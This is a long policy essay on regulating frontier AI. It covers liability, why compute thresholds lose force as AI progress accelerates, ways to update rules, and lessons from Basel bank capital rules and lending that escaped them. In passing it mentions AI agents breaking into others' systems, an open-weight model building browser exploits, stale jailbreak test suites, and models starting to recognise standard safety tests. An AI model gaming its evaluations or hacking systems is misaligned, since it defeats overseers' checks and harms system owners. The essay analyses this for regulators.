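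Outcome liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, whichever precaution it neglected. Nobody has to list the precautions in advance, and a precaution that nobody measures can still save the developer money. In Qi's example, a tax equal to the expected harm of releasing a model closes 54 per cent of the gap in social welfare between an unregulated race and the best outcome. Some of the gap remains because the first firm still gets the larger market share, and adding a minimum standard closes the rest. Real liability would probably do less than Qi's tax, because a victim has to prove what caused the harm and the company may be unable to pay.

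Liability is also hard to get through a legislature. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers liable for critical harms. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, ended one message announcing the main provisions of SB 53 with "No liability". The SB 53 amendments that took internal-use assessments out of public view also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

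Existing law might reach some cases. LawAI thinks prosecutors could try applying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, to developers whose AI agents break into other people's systems. Courts would have to decide whether a company can intend something its model did. LawAI therefore wants Congress to amend the Act to cover companies that recklessly cause such break-ins.

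A developer that expects to pay for an incident has a reason to keep quiet about it or not to look for it. LawAI suggests that the EU could protect developers from sanctions for incidents they report, as aviation regulators do. Full protection would weaken the incentive to be careful, so a legislature could waive fines for promptly reported incidents but keep the developer liable to the people it harmed.

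## Keeping the rules current as AI advances

Legislators can close only the gaps they know about, and new gaps open as models improve, even when no developer is trying to get around the law. Suppose a law requires laboratories A and B to test each new model with the same 10,000 jailbreak prompts and keep the jailbreak success rate below 5 per cent. After a year or two, both might pass in an afternoon, and the test would no longer constrain them. If A then wanted to spend two months testing for a newer danger, B could release first, just as it could before the law.

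A minimum standard can also stay binding while requiring the wrong thing. Suppose the law makes each laboratory spend $20 million testing whether its model can write working malware. Once every new model can, nobody learns anything from the tests. The laboratories still bear equal costs, but the spending no longer improves safety, and none of them has to check whether its model could take over the work of its own researchers.

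### How fast the models are improving

The best public measure of the pace of AI progress is METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI's help with research. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

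Progress was already fast in the period METR used for comparison. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch AI's index of AI abilities had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speedup coming in April 2024. METR used an internal version of the same index. If both estimates are right, Anthropic is now progressing nearly four times as fast as the leading developers did before April 2024. Legislators who reviewed a law every year would then see nearly as much progress between reviews as they would have seen in four years at the old pace.

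Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that Anthropic's researchers must be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI, because they still have to wait for computing to run their experiments. She calls the figure very uncertain and compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. At that rate, a 90-day public consultation would last about two and a half years for the researchers.

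AI is also getting cheaper to use. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but less than fivefold a year after two years.

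Minimum safety standards that cover only the leading developers stop controlling a dangerous ability once other developers can offer it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If the cost of hacking fell at the average rate, the same attack would cost about $77 after one year. This estimate is rough because none of the five benchmarks behind that average measures hacking. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article also noted that AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall in price may come from investors' money instead of better technology.

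### What a compute threshold counts

The thresholds in the European and American laws count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. The European threshold is 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and the American threshold is 10^26. A chip doing 10^15 operations a second, roughly the top speed of Nvidia's H100, would need 317 years to reach 10^25. Ten thousand such chips would reach 10^25 in 12 days and 10^26 in 116 days.

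This number is useful to legislators because a developer knows it before training starts, an inspector can estimate it from the chips used and the training time, and nobody can lower it by deliberately doing badly on a test. Developers seldom publish it, though, so it is hard to count the models above each threshold. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. Far fewer had passed 10^26, although Epoch estimated that the largest had used about four times that amount.

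Both thresholds cover more developers every year, so a threshold that once covered a few leaders comes to include companies well behind them. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A developer that needed 116 days to reach 10^26 operations and kept the same share of those chips would need 35 days a year later and 11 the year after.

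Meanwhile, the same line lets through abilities that it used to catch, because developers find ways to train an equally capable model with less computing. Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations, and that the computing it needs falls threefold a year. After one year, a developer can build the same ability with 10^26 operations, and any further saving takes it below the American line. After two years it needs about 3.3 × 10^25, and after 37 months it drops below the European line as well. In general, if the ability first takes C operations and the threshold is T, the law loses sight of it after

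log(C/T) / log 3 years.

At that point a newcomer could train a model as dangerous as the one that worried the legislators, and owe the state almost nothing.

The threefold rate is an assumption, and METR's findings suggest that it may be too slow. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines "effective compute" as the computing a developer would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's algorithms. Doubling both computing and algorithmic efficiency therefore quadruples effective compute. Suppose that chips and algorithms each used to contribute a factor of three a year, or nine together. Doubling that pace would fit two years of growth into one, a factor of 81 (9 × 9). If chips still contribute three, algorithms must contribute 27 (3 × 3 × 3), which is three years of their former progress in one. Cotra puts this speedup at 2.5 to 3 times.

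With algorithms improving 27-fold a year, the compute needed for the dangerous ability would fall below the American threshold after four months and below the European one after about a year. Using METR's lower figure of 1.4 instead of two, it would fall below the American threshold after about seven months. Other developers would probably take longer, because Anthropic keeps its best methods secret.

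The thresholds also don't count the computing a model uses after training, even though letting a model work on a problem for much longer often improves its answer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running the benchmarks it studied stayed flat or rose even as the price of a given level of performance fell. OpenAI reportedly spent $3,000 to run a model for a breakthrough score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. Suppose B trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold, and lets it work a hundred times as long on each hard problem. It might match A's larger model on those problems, yet only A would have to report on its tests. Counting operations during use would not solve this either because, as Bogaart and colleagues note, the performance of chips running models can improve much more than their raw speed suggests.

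No single adjustment can correct both errors. If regulators raise the threshold to keep only the leaders above it, models with dangerous abilities will fall below it sooner. If they lower it threefold every year, a developer with a constant share of the world's chips ends up ten times further above it each year, and university groups will eventually have to file risk reports. Which way the threshold should move depends on the purpose of the rule. A common waiting period is meant to stop the leaders from racing, so its threshold should rise with them. A rule about helping people make biological weapons has to cover any developer whose models have that ability, including small companies.

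### How long the rules take

The last column of the table shows how far the computing needed for a fixed ability would fall during each step, again assuming it falls threefold a year.

| Step | Period | Time taken | Fall in computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to publication | April 2021 to July 2024 | 39 months | about 35-fold |
| First EU harmonised standard for AI, from request to publication | May 2023 to October 2026 | 41 months | about 43-fold |
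| New York's RAISE Act, from signature to taking effect | December 2025 to January 2027 | 12 months | threefold |
| EU Code of Practice, drafting | September 2024 to July 2025 | 9 months | about 2.3-fold |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI, from proposal to adoption | November 2025 to May 2026 | 6 months | about 1.7-fold |

The fastest of these was a law that postponed other laws. The EU's AI Act has rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, as well as the rules for general-purpose models described earlier. It states the duties for high-risk systems in broad terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Act presumes that a company following such a standard complies with the matching duty.

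European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, follows what happened to the standards. The Commission asked for them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that date, and then missed a second one in August 2025. With the duties due to apply on 2 August 2026 and no standards to define them, the Parliament and the Council adopted the Digital Omnibus on 29 May, nine weeks before the deadline. These are the dates now in force:

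| Date | What applies | Changed by the Omnibus? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited uses of AI | No |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | No |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules already in force | No |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans, and transparency duties for some older systems that generate content | Added |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | Postponed from August 2026 |
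| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 |

Frontier developers gained little from the delay, since their duties took effect on schedule. No harmonised standards covered those duties, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. The Code of Practice was used instead. Experts wrote it in less than a quarter of the time the first harmonised standard took, and it came out weeks before the duties began. But it gives developers less certainty than a harmonised standard would, because signing it does not create a legal presumption that they comply.

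The postponement also put developers that prepared early at a disadvantage. If A had hired staff and run tests to be ready for August 2026 while B did nothing, A would have paid for more than a year of compliance before it was required. B would have learned that it can gain by waiting, and A might wait next time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus for a different reason. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. That time will help only if the standards are ready by the new dates. One, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

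### Ways to update a rule without passing a new one

Amodei connects the problem to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He notes that Congress can take several years to act, and worries that even the steps policymakers are now taking are at least a year behind AI's progress. Legislators can include ways to update the rules in the law, but each one leaves developers with less certainty or voters with less control.

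Under delegated rule-making, the legislature sets the purpose and an agency changes the details. The AI Act lets the Commission move the 10^25 threshold as algorithms and chips improve, unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months. The Commission can also apply the systemic-risk duties to a model below the threshold. A developer may therefore start a training run under one threshold and finish it under another, and voters cannot remove the officials who made the change. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Congress would have to explicitly give an agency the power to move a threshold, or a developer could challenge each change in court.

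A capability trigger imposes a duty when a model can do a particular thing, however much computing it took. This ties the rule to the danger, but somebody has to judge whether the model has the capability. Anthropic's safety policy has a trigger for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Cotra's summary, the trigger applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the week that METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra read METR's report as evidence that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

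Anthropic wrote this trigger itself and had unlimited access to the evidence. A company facing a fine or a pause would have much more reason to dispute the result. A capability trigger also comes too late for some purposes, because nobody knows what a model can do until training is well under way, and thieves could steal the weights before then. It works better with a fairly low compute threshold. Every developer above the threshold would register, secure its weights and let outsiders run a short, secret test, and the results would determine which expensive duties applied.

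Scheduled review is the gentlest way to update the rules. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to reconsider the law's definitions every year from January 2027 and recommend changes. Developers know the rules between reviews, and elected legislators make every decision. If legislators ignore the recommendations, the old definitions stay in force.

A sunset clause puts more pressure on the legislature because the rule ends on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it. But if they cannot agree, the rule disappears. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. A safety floor with a sunset clause would also give B a reason to stall as the date approached, since any safety work it put off until then might never become compulsory. A legislature could avoid this by letting only the threshold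 expire and having a lower one replace it automatically, so that developers would be the ones asking for a vote.

A law can also refer to a standard that an outside body keeps up to date. If the law automatically adopts each new edition, engineers can change the tests without a vote in the legislature, but a private body then writes part of the law. The frontier developers employ many of the people who know enough to sit on that body's committees, so A and B could end up writing their own duties. If the law names one edition, the legislature keeps control but the standard goes out of date. The outside body may also be late, as happened in Europe.

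Emergency powers are the quickest way to respond to a new danger. An official who learns on Monday that a new model can hack into power stations could stop its release on Tuesday. These powers also give developers the least certainty, and the advocacy group ARI's complaint about releases blocked on unspecified criteria shows how such a power can look to outsiders. The law could require officials to give written reasons for an emergency order, and the order could expire after 60 days unless a court or the legislature extended it. It should also bind every developer with a comparable model, because stopping only the developer that looked for the danger and reported it would penalize that developer for being careful.

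Some rules need less updating than others. The common waiting period, for example, becomes stricter without amendment as AI speeds up research. Legislators can also decide in advance what would justify a change. Amodei suggests that drug regulators set out now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI simulations in place of some slower tests, so that they can switch as soon as the simulations work. An AI law could similarly drop a test if all new models passed it, or all failed it, for a year, and add a test when two independent evaluators had shown a new danger.

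A regulator could also have more power to tighten the rules than to loosen them. It might be able to add a test immediately, for up to six months, while the legislature decided whether to keep it. Removing a test would need the full procedure. Developers would lose some certainty about the rules, but a new test would apply to all of them on the same day.

### Whether a joint project would adapt faster

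Changing the rules of a joint project would require persuading fewer people. Its managers would see test results as they came in, and could add a new test the next day without a bill, a public consultation or a lawsuit. No rival inside the project could sell a model while the managers were deciding.

The managers of a joint project could loosen its rules as quickly as they could tighten them. In the worked example, the project loosened its rules to stay ahead of an outsider, but managers could also drop a test because of a false rumour about a rival, or because a government wanted a result before an election. Under binding standards, someone would have to change a statute first, and the delay would give others time to object.

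How quickly safety standards could change would also depend on who had to agree. If MacAskill's plan treated a change to a standard as an ordinary decision, the United States could make it alone in a day, but one government would then control the standards for the most powerful AI in the world. If the plan treated the change as a major decision, the founders would have to negotiate, and they might take as long as the EU did over the Omnibus.

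The plan's limit of 10^27 operations for countries outside the project would also become outdated. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell threefold a year, after three years a country outside the project could stay within the limit and still train a model as capable as one that now takes 2.7 × 10^28 operations. Lowering the limit to match would mean asking other countries to accept a stricter one every year, and they would have less and less reason to agree.

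A project would probably adapt faster in the right direction if one person could tighten a standard but loosening it took a vote. It would also need staff who checked whether tests still worked and who did not report to managers with deadlines to meet. A regulator could have both the rule and the staff, and if it supervised several developers it could learn from all of them. If one developer found that its models had started to recognise a standard test, the regulator could warn its inspectors at another developer that week, while a single project would have to notice the problem by itself.

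## How bank capital rules levelled the field and where lending escaped them

In 1988, bank supervisors from the main industrial countries met in Basel, Switzerland, and agreed on a common safety standard, a minimum amount of capital for large international banks. One aim was to stop careful banks from losing business to rivals that took more risk. Governments have since revised the Basel accord twice, and economists have measured how banks responded and where lending moved to escape the rules.

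### Why holding more capital costs a bank business

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its shareholders, rather than money it has borrowed. Suppose a bank makes $100 of loans using $8 from shareholders and $92 from depositors and other lenders. If $5 of the loans go bad, the shareholders lose $5 and the depositors lose nothing. If the bank had only $4 of capital, the same losses would bankrupt it, and the last dollar of loss would fall on depositors or on the government that insures them.

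Raising money from shareholders costs a bank more than borrowing it. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, explain that debt brings tax benefits, that underwriters charge more to sell shares than bonds, and that investors mark down a company's shares when it announces a new issue, because managers may be selling shares they know are overpriced.

Suppose shareholders expect 12 per cent a year and lenders accept 4. A bank with $8 of capital behind a $100 loan pays $4.64 a year for its funds ($0.96 to shareholders and $3.68 to lenders). A rival with $4 of capital pays $4.32, so it can charge the borrower 0.32 percentage points less and earn the same return. Large banks make most of their corporate loans at no more than 2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, so the more cautious bank, with $8 of capital, would have to give up about a sixth of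 that margin to match the rival's price.

Some economists think this cost is exaggerated. A bank with more capital is safer, so its shareholders and lenders should both accept lower returns, which in an idealised market would fully offset the cost of using more capital. Aiyar and his colleagues acknowledge these doubts but cite many studies in which banks cut lending after losing capital. If new capital were cheap, the banks could have raised more instead.

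### How the 1988 accord came about

After Mexico and other Latin American countries had trouble repaying American banks in 1982, the Reagan administration asked Congress for more money for the International Monetary Fund. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a think tank, Congress agreed but demanded that American banks hold more capital. The banks objected that foreign rivals, particularly Japanese ones, already had an advantage because their own countries' rules were looser, so Congress tied the capital increase to an international agreement.

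By January 1987, Japanese banks had won more than a third of international lending and were expanding in London as well as New York. That month, American and British regulators announced a common capital standard that they could also apply to foreign banks operating in their markets. Japan and the other large economies preferred to negotiate. The Basel accord followed in July 1988, and banks had until the end of 1992 to comply.

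The usual explanation is that the accord solved a collective action problem, since every government wanted safer banks but none wanted to put its own at a disadvantage. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue instead that politicians sometimes propose international rules to escape a dilemma at home, and design them to move costs onto other countries. American politicians had to satisfy both voters who wanted stricter banking rules and banks that did not want to lose customers. An accord that also raised costs for Japanese banks would please both. In their account, other governments signed only after the United States had used its financial market power to remove the existing arrangement as an option.

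If the accord was meant to take away Japanese banks' advantage, it seems to have worked badly. According to Aiyar and his colleagues, the negotiators set the minimum close to the ratios that banks already had, so that few would need to raise much new capital. Japan also won the right for its banks to count 45 per cent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital, which was generous while Japanese share prices were soaring. *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks (1996)* found that the accord made shareholders of Japanese banks 31.63 per cent richer but had no significant effect on shareholders of other banks. This suggests that investors did not expect the accord to remove the Japanese advantage, though their expectations may differ from what the banks later paid for funds.

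The rules let Japanese banks count unrealised gains on shares as capital. After share prices collapsed in 1990, the banks lost much of the capital they had counted on shortly before the deadline, and they cut back their lending abroad. The same 8 per cent minimum therefore had very different effects in Tokyo and New York, depending on what each government counted as capital.

The difference between the usual explanation and Oatley and Nabors's matters to anyone who wants other countries to join minimum AI safety standards. On the usual account, governments sign once they believe their rivals will comply. If Oatley and Nabors are right, governments sign when staying out becomes worse for them than joining, and a country with a large market can bring that about.

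### Why the same loan could need $8 or nothing

The 1988 accord set a bank's minimum capital at 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. A risk weight is a percentage that reflects how dangerous regulators consider a type of loan:

capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent.

A loan to a company had a weight of 100 per cent, so a $100 loan needed $8 of capital. A home mortgage of the same size had a weight of 50 per cent and needed $4.

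These categories were crude. A loan to a secure company and a loan to a struggling one both needed $8 of capital, but the struggling company paid more interest, so banks had a reason to prefer it. Basel II, the revision that came into force in Britain in 2007, let some banks use their own models to calculate risk. Aiyar and his colleagues note that this substantially reduced the risk-weighted assets of many British banks. Those banks therefore needed less capital just before the worst banking crisis in decades. Regulators who let AI developers define their own levels of acceptable risk take a similar chance.

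A bank could go further by moving the loan off its books, as Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) describe in *Securitization without risk transfer*. The bank set up a conduit, a separate legal entity that bought loans and other assets, which typically took three to five years to mature. The conduit paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, mostly to money market funds. These IOUs usually fell due within 30 days, and the conduit repaid each batch by selling another. The bank promised to buy the paper at full price if no one else would.

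Regulators required banks to hold as much capital against a credit guarantee, which covers borrowers' failure to repay, as against the loan itself. They required none against a liquidity guarantee, which covers a temporary shortage of cash, if the credit line ran for less than a year. Banks wrote liquidity guarantees that ended if the conduit's assets defaulted, but defined default so narrowly that the conduit's paper would almost always fall due before the guarantee ended. Banks therefore carried nearly all the risk of the loans without having to hold capital against it.

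The table uses the same assumption as before, that shareholders expect 8 percentage points more than lenders.

| How a bank backs $100 of lending | Capital needed | Extra yearly cost of that capital |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate loan on its own books | $8.00 | 64 cents |
| Home mortgage on its own books | $4.00 | 32 cents |
| Corporate loan in a conduit, with a credit line of under a year, 1988 accord | None | None |
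| The same arrangement in the United States from 2004 | $0.80 | 6 cents |

Most conduits also had a credit guarantee covering 5 to 10 per cent of their assets, so banks typically avoided holding 90 to 95 per cent of the capital they would otherwise have needed.

American authorities had a chance to close this gap after the energy company Enron, which had hidden debts in similar vehicles, collapsed in 2001. Accounting officials told banks to include conduits in their published accounts, and the growth of conduits stalled while banks waited to see whether capital requirements would rise too. In July 2004, bank regulators kept conduit assets out of the risk-weighted total and set the capital requirement for a liquidity guarantee at a tenth of the normal one. The conduit market doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007.

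### Where the losses fell in 2007

Acharya and his colleagues matched credit-rating reports on 938 conduits with data on the banks behind them. Commercial banks, which faced the strictest capital rules, sponsored about three-quarters of the market. Among large banks, those with less equity relative to total assets were more likely to issue paper backed by liquidity guarantees. The researchers found no such pattern for guarantees that saved no capital, which suggests that avoiding the rules was an important motive.

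Spain and Portugal did not allow banks to save capital this way, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, but together with the stall and recovery in the American market, they suggest that conduits grew where the rules let banks use them to save capital.

On 9 August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage investments. Within a day, the extra interest that buyers demanded for overnight conduit paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Many refused to buy at all, and by December the market had shrunk to $833 billion. Banks had to honour their guarantees. Only 2.5 per cent of the paper defaulted, so outside investors lost little. The banks lost an estimated $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming that the assets lost 5 to 15 per cent of their value.

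Some banks' promises to support their conduits exceeded their own capital. Citigroup's conduits held $93 billion, compared with its $91 billion of core capital. The Dutch bank ABN Amro had $69 billion in conduits and $31 billion of capital, so a 10 per cent loss on the conduits would have used up 22 per cent of its capital. The rules had equalised the capital ratios that banks reported but left them free to compete by taking risks those ratios did not capture.

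### Foreign branches in Britain

Conduits let banks hide their own risk, and lending can also move to competitors that the rule does not cover. Aiyar and his colleagues could measure how much lending moved this way in Britain between 1998 and 2007 because the regulator there set a separate capital minimum for each bank, while most countries set the same 8 per cent minimum for every bank. The British minimums ranged from 8 to 23 per cent and averaged 10.8.

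The regulator reviewed each bank every 18 to 36 months and paid most attention to its organisation, systems and reporting. It did not closely analyse how quickly a bank's lending was growing. Aiyar and his colleagues could therefore treat a higher minimum capital requirement as a cause of changes in lending, with little risk that the lending had caused the requirement. They also allowed for changes in demand for loans by tracking employment in the industries each bank lent to.

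The British minimums applied to 104 banks in the data, including the British subsidiaries of foreign banks. They did not apply to 173 branches of foreign banks, because a branch is legally part of its parent and follows the rules of the parent's home country. A bank in London under a 12 per cent minimum could compete for the same customer as a branch under an 8 per cent minimum.

When the regulator raised minimum capital requirements, the regulated banks cut their lending, and the branches made up for about a third of the reduction by lending more.

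That is a substantial leak, but two-thirds of the effect remained. The true leak may have been larger, because the study did not measure borrowing from lenders abroad or through bonds. Aiyar and his colleagues expected those substitutes to matter less, since lenders need local knowledge to judge most borrowers.

Basel III, the revision that followed the financial crisis, addresses this kind of gap. A country can require extra capital of up to 2.5 per cent during a lending boom, and supervisors in other member countries then apply the same rate to their own banks' loans there. The requirement depends on where the borrower is, so a foreign branch gains nothing from having its head office elsewhere.

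### Lending that left the banks

Supervisors cannot use that repair on lenders that are not banks. Economists use the term "shadow banks" for such lenders that do a bank's work with less regulation. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (2018) that shadow banks' share of new American home mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015.

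Regulation and online technology were both possible causes of the growth in shadow banking. To separate them, Buchak and colleagues used four changes that had made mortgage lending harder for banks, including higher capital requirements and a wave of lawsuits. These changes affected some parts of the country more than others, depending on which banks operated there. Banks retreated further in the places where the changes affected them most, as expected if regulation mattered, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. Using a model of the mortgage market, the researchers attributed roughly 60 per cent of the growth to regulation and roughly 30 per cent to technology. An earlier draft, which Chicago Booth's *What’s Driving the Growth in ‘Shadow Banking’* summarises, put the shares at up to 55 and 35 per cent, so the split depends somewhat on the model.

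Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of Shadow Banking*, studied large corporate loans that several lenders share. Using confidential supervisory records, they compared how different lenders treated the same loan at the same time, so differences between borrowers could not explain the results. They also used parts of the American version of Basel III that banks had not expected. Banks with less capital kept smaller shares of their loans, especially loans with higher capital requirements, and non-banks took over the shares they gave up.

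*The Rise of Shadow Banking* reports that during the 2008 crisis, loans funded by non-banks that relied on unstable short-term money were less likely to be renewed when they fell due. Borrowers who had avoided the cost of bank regulation could therefore lose their lender in the middle of the crisis.

Lending has continued to shift away from banks. In *Revitalizing Bank Mortgage Lending, One Step with Basel*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, reports that banks made about 60 per cent of new American mortgages in 2008 and 35 per cent in 2023. She acknowledges that the 2008 figure was unusually high because several large non-bank lenders had just failed. Banks' share of corporate lending fell from 48 per cent in 2015 to 29 per cent in 2025, according to *When regulation reshapes markets* (Bowman, 2026). Some of the business went to private credit funds, which raise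 money from investors such as pension funds and lend it to companies.

Banks now finance many of these competitors. Bowman complains that the rules treat a bank's loan to a private credit fund more favourably than a loan to a creditworthy company. If the fund's investors agree to bear the first losses, the risk weight on the bank's loan can be as low as 20 per cent. If a company borrows $100 from such a fund, and the fund borrows $60 of it from a bank, the bank needs 96 cents of capital, compared with $8 for lending the company $100 directly. Part of the saving is justified, since the investors would lose $40 before the bank lost anything. But the bank is still exposed to the company, and supervisors can see less of the risk. Bowman says the Fed's reporting codes put hedge funds, private equity funds and private credit funds in the same category. The Fed plans to collect more detailed figures.

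Non-bank financial institutions held $256.8 trillion worldwide at the end of 2024, or 51 per cent of all financial assets, according to the latest annual figures from the Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body that monitors the financial system. Their assets had grown by 9.4 per cent in a year, twice as fast as those of banks. These totals overstate how much activity has escaped bank regulation, because they include investment funds and other institutions that do little of what banks do. The Board tracks activities with bank-like risks separately. Non-banks' share of all assets is no higher than it was before the pandemic.

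### Basel III in 2026

Governments agreed on the main parts of Basel III in 2010 and the final parts in 2017, but by December 2026 they still had not applied all of it. The European Union introduced most of the final rules in January 2025 but postponed the part on banks' trading until 2027. That same month, Britain delayed its start date to January 2027, partly to see what the United States would do.

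American regulators have since changed direction. Their 2023 proposal would have raised capital requirements by an estimated 16 per cent for the affected banks, and a 2024 version by 9 per cent for the largest ones, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). In March 2026, they proposed three new rules that together would lower requirements by an expected 4.8 per cent for the biggest banks, 5.2 per cent for midsize ones and 7.8 per cent for smaller ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) states that capital would remain well above its level before the financial crisis. On 1 December, Bowman told Congress that she expected the Fed to approve the final rules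 by the end of the year, according to Schroeder's *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year* (2026).

Leakage is one of the official reasons for the reduction. Under the March proposal, the risk weight on loans to companies that a bank considers safe would fall from 100 to 65 per cent. Under the basic 8 per cent minimum, a bank would then need $5.20 of capital for a $100 loan instead of $8. Bowman hopes banks will win back some of the customers they have lost. She argues that some riskier lending belongs outside banks, in funds whose investors cannot withdraw their money quickly.

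When lending moves to firms the rules don't cover, a regulator can extend the rules to those firms or ease them for banks. The Fed can lower banks' requirements itself but has limited power to extend them to other lenders. AI regulators could end up in the same position. If small developers exempt from testing win customers from a laboratory that must test, the laboratory will ask for less testing, and an agency with no authority over the small developers may find it easiest to agree.

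### How far the comparison holds for AI

Conduits and private credit funds relied on money or promises from the banks that the rules covered. An AI developer could do something similar by paying a start-up to train a model just below the compute threshold, supplying the compute and training data, and keeping the right to use the result. A rule that counted only the developer's own training runs would not cover this. Regulators could treat any model that a developer finances or has a right to use as the developer's own, as a capital rule can do with a loan that a bank guarantees.

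Safety standards will be harder to apply to AI developers than capital rules are to banks, because the safety of a model has no measure comparable to a bank's capital ratio. An inspector can recalculate that ratio from the bank's accounts, and every bank measures its loans in money. Even so, banks cut their capital requirements by using their own risk models and by carefully defining "default". AI developers would have more room to weaken their requirements in similar ways.

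Banks also have strong reasons to stay inside the system. They need a licence to take insured deposits, which are a cheap and stable source of money, and they can borrow from the central bank in a crisis. A lender that leaves gives up both, which limits how much lending can escape. An AI developer outside a safety floor would lose nothing comparable unless the law tied the floor to something it needed, such as access to customers, chips or cloud computing. Online mortgage lenders had a dependence of this kind. Chicago Booth reports that they relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that support the mortgage market. The government could have used that support to impose conditions on lenders that its banking rules did not reach.

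Partial coverage worked fairly well in banking. British requirements still reduced lending, although lending that escaped the rules offset a third of the reduction, and each loan with more capital behind it made the banks a little safer. Partial coverage would also reduce some dangers from AI. If most widely used models refuse to help with fraud, there will probably be less fraud, even if a few models still help. But a single developer outside the rules might cause a catastrophe, and in the worked example a floor that did not bind C sometimes left the risk higher than having no rule at all.

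Bank regulators also had time to learn from failures, because governments could rescue the banks and then rewrite the rules. Regulators in the United States ended the special treatment of conduits in 2010, more than two years after the run, when banks had already absorbed the losses. A regulator can likewise correct an AI safety floor after a fraud or a limited cyberattack, but for loss of control it would have to look for arrangements like conduits before anything went wrong.

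## Developers in other countries

A national safety standard can require domestic laboratories to test their models, but not laboratories abroad. In Britain, foreign bank branches replaced about a third of the lending lost when other banks faced stricter capital rules. AI developers abroad could likewise win customers from laboratories delayed by testing, and might also overtake them. For the American companies that lead the field, the most important foreign rivals are Chinese.

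### How far behind Chinese developers are

The best AI model that anyone could download in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares its score on a broad index of abilities with the scores of closed models, whose weights the developers keep private. The first closed model to score as well was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 93 days before 3 December. The gap had been 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, and it grew by a day each day after that because nobody published a better open-weight model.

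This method counts the model as available too late. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot was already selling access to it on 23 October, so customers had a match for Fable 5.1 after only 52 days.

The gap in hacking is wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills. The highest-scoring open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), at 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, note that this falls between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and that the leading models had reached 171. They also caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

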